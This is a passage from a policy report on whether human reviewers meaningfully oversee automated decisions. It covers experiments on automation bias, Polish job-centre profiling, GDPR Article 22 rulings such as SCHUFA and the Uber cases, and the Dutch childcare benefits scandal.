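Selective adherence is also hard to tell from ordinary prejudice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that their participants followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences. But someone who would have chosen the German applicant anyway will agree with an AI that prefers Germans, even if she never looks at the grade. Their analysis found that personal preferences influenced choices about as much with an AI as without one.

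### One hundred and six experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines gains and losses, as the arithmetic would lead us to expect. When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse. The losses were in tasks where people chose between given options, as a loan officer does, while tasks such as writing tended to show gains.

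An agency can easily misread such results if it only compares its caseworkers' errors before and after buying the software. Suppose caseworkers alone make 10 errors in every 100 cases, caseworkers with software make seven, and the software alone makes five. The agency will see three fewer errors and may credit the combination of caseworkers and software, but the caseworkers' involvement led to two more errors than the software would have made alone.

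The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected date from 2020 to mid-2023, before current AI models. If newer systems make fewer errors, the table above suggests that reviewers will find it harder to improve on them. The effect of newer systems on the reviewers themselves is less clear. Unlike a system that gives only a score, a language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong recommendation, and the older experiments cannot show how reviewers react to such arguments.

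### Polish job centres

Observing reviewers at work can show the effects of managers, queues and habits that short experiments miss. The most detailed European case is the Polish software that sorted job seekers into three groups, or profiles.

According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, the software added up points for the answers to 24 questions, from 0 to 8 for each answer. A higher total supposedly meant that a person was harder to employ. Anyone with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and anyone with more than 59 into the third. Being a woman added one point. In practice, people in the third profile lost access to most training and job subsidies, although they could keep their free health insurance without having to look for work.

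A counsellor filled in 16 of the answers during an interview and could then change the profile that the software assigned. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* cites ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Many knew they could make changes, since 49.3% had changed a profile at least once.

To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff also feared trouble with supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

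Counsellors are unlikely to have left the profiles alone because the software was right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the software relied on unreliable data and misapplied a psychometric model, and that its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of their analysis. In a government evaluation that AlgorithmWatch cites, 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

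The counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, which also limits how many errors they can have corrected. If one profile in ten was wrong, every 10,000 profiles included 1,000 wrong ones, and the counsellors changed at most 58 of them. They would therefore have corrected fewer than 6% of the errors, even if every change was a correction.

However, counsellors could also influence the result by choosing the answers. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 options, none of which was homelessness. One counsellor said she ticked "too much competition" if a client had no address. Others made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe staff who were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to overrule it, but quietly worked around it.

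The official rate therefore understates how much people influenced the profiles. These figures don't show whether the workarounds made the profiles more accurate, but one clear disadvantage was that they left no record. If a thousand counsellors had openly changed the profiles of homeless clients, the ministry might have noticed that its questionnaire lacked an answer for them. Because counsellors ticked "too much competition" instead, the questionnaire appeared to work.

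### What an override rate can show

The rate of 0.58% would prove very little without the other evidence from Poland. If a system is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer overturns 1% of its outputs, but so does a reviewer who never opens a file and overturns one case in 100 at random. If each reviews 10,000 cases, 100 of which the machine got wrong, the perfect reviewer leaves no errors and the random one leaves about 198, half of them correct outputs that were overturned.

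The same caution applies to VioGén, software that helps Spanish police assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS reports that an external audit found officers followed the software's recommendation in 95% of cases. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, the officers could in principle be correcting every error, but if it is wrong 20% of the time, they miss at least three quarters of its errors. Judging whether the 95% figure is alarming therefore requires some idea of how often VioGén is wrong.

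High override rates are no more reassuring than low ones, because reviewers may be disagreeing with good advice as well as bad, as the recruiters and bankers did. To interpret either rate, an organisation has to recheck a sample of cases, including some where the reviewer agreed with the machine, because any missed errors are among those cases.

### Making reviewers better

Many proposals for improving human oversight aim to make reviewers more sceptical. This usually raises both the share of wrong recommendations they correct (d) and the share of right ones they overturn (f). Suppose the loan officer attends a course on the software's failures, and his d rises from 30% to 50% while his f rises from 2% to 4%. He now corrects six errors a month but adds about nine, so the bank's decisions are worse than before the course.

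A person can become less biased towards a machine by distrusting all of its outputs, which should affect how one reads the research behind the EDPS's advice to show operators real failures. Training is more likely to help if it teaches the officer which cases the software gets wrong, such as applicants with two employers, so that he looks harder at those and leaves the others alone.

More time should help, because reviewers who have time to examine the evidence can find errors and recognise correct outputs. The EDPS points to aviation research, which found that people tend not to look for contradictory information once a computer has given them an answer, and time pressure can make this worse. The Polish interviews fit this explanation. But the counsellors were also short-staffed, under electronic surveillance and worried about their supervisors, so nobody can say how many more profiles they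 would have corrected in a 20-minute interview.

Some hospitals encourage doctors to make a judgement before seeing the machine's, which gives them their own opinion to compare with the output. This can reduce deference to the machine, but doctors should sometimes defer, and the practice doesn't help them decide when. If they always keep their own answer when the two differ, their error rate will be the same as if the machine did not exist.

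The evidence on whether explanations help reviewers is contradictory. The EDPS cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that well-designed explanations can reduce overreliance, and work by Bansal and colleagues finding that explanations can increase it. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and there was money at stake. But the 220 clinicians mentioned earlier did worse when simple explanations accompanied wrong advice. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, every participant with an AI saw how each characteristic affected the grade, and this did not lead them to prefer the fair AI. An explanation probably helps only if it lets the reviewer check something, such as whether the bank has the right salary.

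Accountability can make reviewers either more or less likely to accept the machine's errors. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Polish counsellors had to justify a decision only if they disagreed with the software, which gave them a reason to agree. A job centre could instead pick one decision in 20 at random and ask the counsellor to justify it, whether or not she had changed the profile.

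Another option is to review fewer cases. Suppose the bank's software can identify the 40 applications where its recommendations are least certain, and these contain eight of its 12 errors. The error rate among them is 20%, so the officer will remove more errors than he adds if he is more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. He is 15 times as likely, so he would remove 2.4 errors and add about 0.6. He would also have six times as long for each application. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that has studied lending, similarly considers human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases.

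A bank officer who reviews only the applications that the software flags as uncertain will miss the errors it makes without flagging them. For example, the software may confuse two women with the same name and still report high confidence. To catch such errors, the bank would have to send him some of the high-confidence cases as well, or give applicants an easy way to complain.

### Between the laboratory and the office

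Recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment rejected clear advice almost half the time, while Polish counsellors changed fewer than one profile in 100. Most of the difference probably arises because disagreeing was easier in the experiment, where participants only had to tick a different box, with no supervisor and no form to fill in. An experiment can therefore make reviewers look much more independent than they would be at work.

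The AI also erred more often in the experiment than it probably would in practice. Dratsch and colleagues made it wrong about 12 of 40 mammograms in the main part of their study, and a hospital would presumably never buy such a system. The EDPS describes it as a well-documented problem that people become less vigilant when failures are rare. A radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion a month may miss it more easily than one who sees several in an afternoon, so d could be lower in practice than in the experiment.

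But experiments can also underestimate reviewers by withholding information they would normally have. A participant who sees six characteristics on a screen cannot telephone the applicant. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is the evaluation Green mentions from Allegheny County, where child protection staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They had information about the families that did not come from the score. Polish counsellors also met the people they profiled, although hardly for long enough to learn much about them.

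The two kinds of evidence are at least partly compatible. Reviewers seem to do best when they have relevant information that the machine lacks and can act on it without penalty. Few of the experiments gave participants such information, and Polish job centres discouraged counsellors from acting on it openly.

### A trial that would settle it

Researchers would have to run a trial in a benefits office to settle the question there, and it would have to last long enough for caseworkers to get used to the software, perhaps a year. They would randomly assign flagged claims to three groups of caseworkers: those who did not see the software's score, those who saw it and had five minutes, and those who saw it and had 15 minutes. The software would record its own output for every claim, so the researchers could calculate how it would have done by itself without letting it refuse anyone.

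An independent team would later check every claim against payslips, calling the employer if necessary, without knowing who had decided the claim or how. The office would then know e, and could measure d and f separately for each group of caseworkers and each type of claimant. It could also see whether d fell over the year.

Such a trial would have to be large, because researchers can measure d only on cases where the machine was wrong. Estimating d to within five percentage points takes about 325 wrong outputs. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, each group that sees the score needs about 6,500 claims. A trial with 400 claims would include only about 20 wrong outputs, and its estimate of d could easily be 20 points too high or too low. Researchers would need fewer claims if they planted errors, as airports do with fictional weapons, but they would have to stop any wrong refusal before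 it reached a claimant.

The benefits office flags 80 claims a month, too few to run the trial alone. A national agency could run it, and would also need it more, because a small error in its estimate of f would affect thousands of people.

For some decisions, even a large trial would not be enough to show whether reviewers catch the machine's errors. An investigator can establish what a cleaner earned in March, but a supermarket chain cannot learn how well the applicants it rejected would have worked unless it hires some of them anyway.

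## When does a decision count as human in law?

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so whether the law treats the caseworker's refusals as human decisions depends on how much she contributed to them. If she contributed enough, the cleaner loses the article's protection, even if the caseworker gets every claim wrong. Since 2022, courts and regulators have been working out how much is enough, and their answers are not entirely consistent.

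### The wording of Article 22

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. For the right to apply, there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Its preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human involvement. These are easy cases because the applicant gets an answer. It is harder to say whether benefits software makes a decision when it flags a claim for checking, since nobody has refused anything yet. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reports in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), its summary of consultation responses, that several respondents wanted to know what exactly a decision is.

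Most disputes concern the word "solely". Regulators and courts have rejected the literal reading, which would exclude any decision a person had a part in, even one where an employee only pressed a key to send the letter.

A legal effect is a change in someone's rights or duties, such as the loss of a benefit. Refusing a loan usually changes no right, because nobody is entitled to a loan, but it can affect the applicant just as much. The effect does not have to be bad, because Article 22 leaves out the word "adverse", which the parallel rule for police and prosecutors includes. The benefits office is therefore probably also making automated decisions when it pays 920 claims without looking at them, and it needs a legal basis for doing so.

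An organisation may fully automate a decision about a person if this is necessary for a contract with them, if EU or national law authorises it, or if they explicitly consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but the GDPR does not require these to include a human reviewer. A benefits agency will usually rely on a law, so a claimant's right to a reviewer may depend on whether their national parliament provided for one. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

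### What an organisation gains by adding a person

A bank that gives a loan officer a real say in each refusal avoids all of these requirements.

| Matter | Software refuses the loan alone | A loan officer with a real say refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to decide this way | The bank needs one of the three exceptions | Article 22 requires none |
| Human review on request | The applicant can demand it if the bank relies on a contract or consent | Article 22 gives her no such right |
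| Explanation of the software's logic | The GDPR entitles her to one | That entitlement is tied to automated decisions |
| Sensitive data | Extra restrictions apply | Only the GDPR's general restrictions apply |

This incentive is reasonable in itself, because it rewards a bank for employing people who really decide, but a token reviewer costs much less. If a bank refuses 10,000 applications a year, reviewing each one for 15 minutes takes 2,500 hours, while reviewing each for 30 seconds takes about 83. If both kinds of review satisfied the law, few banks would choose the longer one.

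Governments have the same incentive. In October 2024, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised the Dutch finance ministry on software that selects people for closer checks. According to a cabinet letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, the main conclusion was that agencies need no specific legislation for such software if any consequences for the person begin only after meaningful human intervention. A minister who can point to human reviewers may therefore avoid taking a bill through parliament.

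The authority later asked the Dutch tax administration how it used such software. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025) reports that the administration used more than 100 selection tools, the oldest from the mid-1990s. The administration said that people intervened in the process for more than three quarters of the tools, and that almost 15% had no human intervention. The authority told it to check whether the intervention was meaningful and asked for a plan by 1 December 2025.

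That check may be difficult. Under European guidelines, an organisation should use its data protection impact assessment to record the degree of human involvement in decisions, but the tax administration had carried out such an assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools. For the rest, it may have little written record of what its staff contribute.

### No token gestures

The data protection authorities' guidelines on automated decisions state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Its oversight of a decision must be more than "a token gesture". The person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data.

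The Dutch authority's consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, March 2025), is meant to make this test usable. It has chapters on the reviewer, the technology, the process and the organisation's governance, each with questions for the people who design the review. Many of its concerns, such as time, training and fear of punishment, also appear in the EDPS paper, but the draft is more specific about what can make a decision "solely automated" even when a person reviews it.

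The law may still treat a decision as automated if the human reviewer cannot consider anything beyond the software's data. For example, fraud software may flag a claim because somebody misplaced a comma in an amount, or because the claimant's address is missing. The reviewer may see at once that the amount is a typing error, or learn that the address is secret for the claimant's protection, but her instructions may prevent her from taking this into account.

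Whether a decision counts as human also depends on when the person gets involved. When the software delivers a complete result and a person only checks it, the decision has "essentially already been made", although a thorough analysis at that stage can still count. According to the draft, it is better for software to supply information on part of the question and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. The draft also warns that a decision becomes more automated the more a person has to adapt to the software, for instance when someone who used to arrange individual solutions can now only click yes or no.

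The reviewer's employer can undermine the review too. In one example, a company that assesses insurance claims tells both its software designers and its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. A reviewer there might have time, training and formal authority, but she is not free to use them.

Like the EDPS, the draft suggests planting errors to test reviewers. An organisation can also mix randomly chosen people in with those the software selected, so that reviewers cannot blindly trust the selection. The draft treats the rate at which reviewers reject results as only a starting point for further investigation.

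Some respondents to the consultation thought meaningful intervention was impossible when nobody could explain the software's data and methods in understandable terms. Others shared the sceptics' fear that organisations would shift responsibility onto individual reviewers. The draft had also warned against this.

The final version of the Dutch Data Protection Authority's whitepaper on meaningful human intervention keeps the earlier version's four-part structure. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) dates it to 23 July 2025, and Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) links to an English text. The authority acknowledges in its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the document does not explain when an outcome is a "decision"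 or when it affects someone significantly. The document is guidance, so a court could disagree with it.

### Flagged airline passengers

An early ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on human review concerned a different law, a 2016 directive that requires airlines to send booking data to national police units. The units compare the data with databases and preset criteria to look for terrorists and serious criminals. A person must review each match, and the authorities may not rely solely on the automated result to make a decision that harms a passenger. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

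In June 2022, in case C-817/19, the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It cited figures showing that in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected the match for at least five of every six people flagged. The Court held that reviewers must document their work and need clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for checking matches and ruling out discrimination. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human involvement. It may be impossible to find out why such a system flagged a passenger, who could then hardly challenge the match in court.

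The figures are evidence against Wagner's suspicion that officers hardly ever disregard this kind of software, though the reviewers were specialist staff who examined matches before passing them on. Human review was also unusually easy in this case, because most of the matches were wrong.

The Court was interpreting the directive, not the GDPR. But it treated human review as a safeguard whose content the law must spell out, and Article 22 of the GDPR does not spell it out.

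### Uber's reviewers

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted information about how the companies' software treated them, and their claim depended on whether the decisions were automated. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the court found that the decisions were automated. They included assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud.

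A driver's income comes from hundreds of ride assignments, so it makes sense to judge them together, even if a single one may seem too trivial to affect anybody significantly.

The outcome of the dispute about deactivated accounts depended on how much humans were involved in the decisions. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków reviewed signs of fraud before the company removed a driver, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court did not, because Uber had not shown that the team's contribution was more than symbolic. For example, Uber had not explained what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before removing them.

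The ruling's main practical effect is that a company claiming its employees made the decision has to show what they did, because a driver cannot know what happened in an office in Kraków. By that standard, the benefits agency would have to show that the caseworker could see more than a score, and her signature alone would not be enough.

### When the score is the decision

The best-known ruling on Article 22, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) from the Court of Justice (CJEU), concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only provided information to its customers, who made the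 decisions themselves.

If SCHUFA was right, the woman could not get an explanation of her score from either company. The lender, which took the decision, did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA did not have to explain it because it had taken no decision. An organisation could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies.

The Court prevented this by holding that the score itself was an automated decision, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judgment relied on a finding that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (Cloisters, *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*). According to Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, the duty to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the credit agency.

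The Court also settled an old argument about whether Article 22 is a right that people must claim or a prohibition. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The benefits agency would therefore break the law by automating a refusal when no exception applies, even if the cleaner had never heard of Article 22.

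After the judgment, a person's sign-off at the lender does much less to make a decision count as human. According to a Dutch government paper published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the judgment covers cases where a person takes the final decision, if that decision mainly depends on the score. Hamburg's data protection commissioner suggested on the day of the judgment that it could reach well beyond credit, DataGuidance (2023) reported. Many AI systems prepare decisions for people, and their suggestions could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role.

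Suppose a court applied this to the benefits office. The caseworker clears about two of the 80 flagged claims each month, so a high score leads to refusal in 97.5% of cases, which seems very close to "almost all". The agency could reply that the Court was worried about decisions split between two companies, while here one agency runs the software and signs the letters. That reply has some force, but the cleaner would lose her explanation much as the woman in the SCHUFA case did, so extending the ruling to her seems reasonable.

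### A refused phone contract

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU considered what that explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's software rated her a poor credit risk, and she wanted to know why.

The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) states that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the automated decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. It does not have to publish the algorithm, and providing a long formula would not be enough. One acceptable method is to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that if trade secrets prevent the company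 from giving the explanation directly, an authority or court can examine the disputed information in a closed procedure and decide what the person may receive.

This kind of explanation could have ended the cleaner's case quickly. The agency could have told her that her score would have been below 70 if one of her wage payments had arrived a week later. She would then have known which payslips to send.

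The Dutch authority published draft guidelines on these explanations in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), organisations should describe the process in general terms to everybody, usually before the decision, and explain the individual result to anyone who asks. They should avoid vague words such as "may" and "possibly". But these duties cover only fully automated decisions. If an agency persuades a court that its caseworker really made the decision, it owes the cleaner less explanation under this part of the GDPR, even if the caseworker cannot explain the score.

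### The €824,990,000 fine

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber over its treatment of drivers between 2018 and 2022. According to Hunton (2026), the authority found that Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and ratings and deactivated accounts without meaningful human involvement. Suspected fraud led to a temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings could lead to a permanent one. Uber had also told drivers too little about this. The authority said Uber had since ended the violations.

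The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French data protection authority through a human rights organisation. The Dutch authority took it over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that complaints from the same drivers had already led to Dutch fines in 2023 and 2024. The latest fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, and the legal maximum is 4%.

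Uber disputes both the facts and the size of the fine. Formosa Deportiva's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966m for automating driver suspensions* gives the company's side in the most detail. Uber said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. It denied ever automating a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports Uber's statement that people are now involved in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

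The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of those 126 drivers, but that count covers only one year and leaves out everyone Uber suspended for suspected fraud. GDPR fines are also meant to deter, and a fine based on the number of victims might not deter a company of Uber's size.

The argument about brief suspensions raises a legal question, because Article 22 covers only decisions with significant effects. A driver who loses an afternoon's work may not be significantly affected, but one who cannot work for two weeks probably is. The dispute about permanent deactivations depends on evidence, and Uber should have records showing who reviewed them.

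According to the European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the appeal was still pending and no court had given a final ruling. The Swiss digital rights group PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to obtain compensation for drivers.

The appeal may do little to clarify how much human involvement is enough. The authority alleges the simplest kind of violation, that nobody looked at these accounts before the software blocked them. A court would have to examine the quality of the human review only if Uber proved that there was one.

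### Rewording the article

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would have kept the three exceptions but made the one for contracts easier to use. A bank could have treated automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

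The main argument for the change is clarity. Since the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 has been a prohibition worded as a right, so a small company could easily misread it. The exception for decisions "necessary" for a contract is also uncertain. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, and a person could in principle assess almost any loan application, so an online lender with 50,000 applications a month cannot be sure that it may automate them. The change might also reduce the number of token reviewers, because a bank that may openly automate has less reason to pretend that an employee decides. Its customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

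Critics can reply that "necessary" would then mean little more than convenient. The exception was supposed to cover cases where the contract depends on automation, and most applicants cannot negotiate how a bank handles their application. Critics can also object that a person can invoke a right, whereas a list of permitted cases is addressed to companies. This objection seems weaker than the one about necessity, because the prohibition would have remained in substance, while the meaning of "necessary" concerns how many decisions companies could automate.

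The Council of the EU seems to have dropped the change from the position it agreed on 21 October 2026, which fits EDRi's reading of its earlier draft. A November summary of the position does not mention automated decisions, although a summary can omit a provision. The Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, so the proposal could still return in the negotiations. The summary gives the end of 2027 as the target for finishing all the simplification laws.

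Neither version changes the word "solely", so the negotiations will not settle how much a reviewer must do.

### The British definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

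The Act puts into statute what the EU has only in guidelines and case law. Its reference to profiling resembles the SCHUFA ruling, since a lender that relies heavily on a score will find it harder to show that its employee was meaningfully involved. But profiling is only one factor, and British courts do not have to follow the SCHUFA judgment, which came after Brexit. The Act does not mention the reviewer's competence, authority or time. It lets a minister specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so a government could make the test stricter or more lenient without a new act.

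Classifying a decision as automated also has different consequences in Britain and the EU. British organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically without needing one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British bank gains less than a German one by adding a token reviewer, because it may automate the decision anyway. But it would still avoid these safeguards and the cost of handling complaints.

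### Questions without an answer

The guidelines and the SCHUFA ruling can lead to different results for the same reviewer. Suppose a loan officer is competent, reads every file for 20 minutes and may reject any recommendation. The software is right 95% of the time, and she can tell when it is, so she agrees with it in 95% of cases. Her decisions look human under the guidelines. But the bank's refusals follow the score in almost all cases, as they did in SCHUFA, where the Court therefore treated the score itself as a decision. A court could avoid the conflict by asking whether she would have decided differently on different facts, but the Court of Justice has not yet adopted that test for Article 22.

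The law still sets no minimum time for a review. The Dutch authority explains in its draft that the right amount of time depends on the context. Five minutes might be plenty to check whether a form is signed but far too little to review a disputed income.

It is also unclear when selecting someone for a check becomes a decision. The Dutch authority allows automated selection if, among other conditions, being selected does not automatically have other significant effects. If a flagged claim waits six weeks for a caseworker, the cleaner may fall behind on her rent before anyone has refused her anything, even though the benefits office would say that it only flags claims. The longer the wait, the more the flag resembles a refusal, and no court has said after how many weeks it becomes one.

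The SCHUFA ruling also leaves the lender's position uncertain. If the agency's score is the automated decision, the lender's refusal might be a second automated decision or an ordinary human decision based on the score. This matters to an applicant who wants a person to reconsider. The agency can correct her score, but only the lender can grant the loan, and it may insist that one of its employees has already decided.

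## Who has been blamed when automated decisions went wrong?

If Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone is right, people will blame the person nearest the machine when an automated decision goes wrong. Opponents of new liability rules tend to expect that the organisation already answers for its systems. Real failures can test both predictions, and the best documented one in Europe is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

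### How the model chose families

The Dutch state covers part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for low-income households. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents sometimes have to return money. In 2013 the tax administration's benefits department introduced a "risk classification model" to find likely errors before it paid childcare and housing benefits.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found in an investigation completed in July 2020 that the model was trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month it compared new and amended applications with those examples, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance from the family's home to the childcare centre. It scored each application between 0 and 1, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled past errors. Officials checked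 the highest-scoring applications, and the department approved low-scoring ones automatically.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The department's director told the authority that this could not produce a high score by itself. The indicator was a poor guide to who was entitled to the benefit, because a French mother registered with a Dutch municipality, for example, is legally resident and can also claim it. The authority concluded that the department had discriminated. A later analysis found that the people the model selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

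The sources give different figures for how many families the model selected. The authority says officials received the 100 riskiest childcare applications each month. The benefits agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts about 26,000 childcare applications between April 2013 and November 2019, or roughly 325 a month. The department also told the authority that staff in principle checked every application scoring above 0.8, which may explain the difference.

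### What the reviewing official could see

An official, not the model, decided whether a family was entitled to the benefit, after looking at the data the parent had entered. She could phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to a service counter. She knew that the system had flagged a possible error, but she could not see which indicators had raised the score, so she had to guess what kind of error it was.

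Dutch officials used some judgment of their own on the cases the model selected. They reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of those cases and left it unchanged or raised it in the other 30 to 40%. By comparison, the caseworker in the hypothetical benefits office clears only 2.5% of her flagged claims. But nobody has rechecked the Dutch reductions, so these figures cannot show how often the officials were right.

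The agency compared 1,200 applications that the model had selected with 1,200 that reached officials through other checks. It found no sign that officials treated the first group more harshly. For example, among childcare applicants who had not fully answered a request for information, officials sent reminders to 71 of 221 in the first group and only 14 of 197 in the second. Without a reminder, the next step was to cut or stop the benefit.

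The agency was investigating itself, although two outside professors reviewed the method and results. It also admitted that its comparison group for housing benefit was unsuitable. Its finding is still plausible, but it is a weak defence because it suggests that officials were strict with everyone they checked, and that the model determined who was checked.

### What happened to the families

The rules on repayment did much of the harm. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the tax administration could reclaim everything it had paid if a signature was missing from a childcare contract or a parent had paid her own share late or incompletely. Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and she receives 96% of it, or €11,520. If she paid only €400 of the remaining €480, the administration could demand the whole €11,520 back over a shortfall of €80.

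An official could label a parent a fraudster even for a small mistake. If a parent with that label had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, the administration assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. She then had to repay at once instead of in instalments. Poorer families received larger benefits, so they faced larger debts. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their homes, and Amnesty also describes unemployment, mental illness and divorce.

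The model can explain only part of the harm. Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax administration, told a parliamentary inquiry in *Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek* that the families' problems occurred between 2010 and 2015. The model started in April 2013. Of the more than 80,000 people it selected for either benefit, about 5,500 are recognised victims of the scandal. The government had already compensated 19,000 parents by June 2021, so the model had selected fewer than a third of the victims. Amnesty International also does not attribute all the harm to the model.

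Amnesty writes that families selected by the model had their payments suspended immediately. The agency says this happened only with new applications, and that families who reported a change kept receiving their old amount during the check. The data protection authority describes delays to the "new" amount, which fits the agency's version better. Even so, a delayed first payment could be serious for a parent starting a job.

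### Resignations, fines and compensation

The Dutch House of Representatives (Tweede Kamer) questioned ministers and officials under oath in late 2020, and Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor van dhr. Uijlenbroek* (2020) records one of the sessions. The committee published its findings that December in Tweede Kamer's *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020). In the debate that followed, the MP Klaas Dijkhoff asked who had done this, according to the Tweede Kamer's record. The committee had blamed the tax administration, the legislature and the courts, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretarissen van Financiën en Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020).

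Menno Snel, the Dutch junior minister responsible for the tax administration, resigned in December 2019, and the whole cabinet followed in January 2021. Resigning did little harm to Prime Minister Mark Rutte's career, since his party won the election two months later and he led the next government too.

The tax administration's violations led to two fines. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) imposed the first, of €2.75 million, on the Minister of Finance as data controller. The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used nationality in the model, and used it in searches for organised fraud. In one search, officials retrieved data on about 6,000 applicants with Ghanaian nationality after an alert about 120 to 150 people. The minister, Wopke Hoekstra, took office in October 2017, after all three violations had begun, so he was fined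 as the holder of the office and not for his personal conduct.

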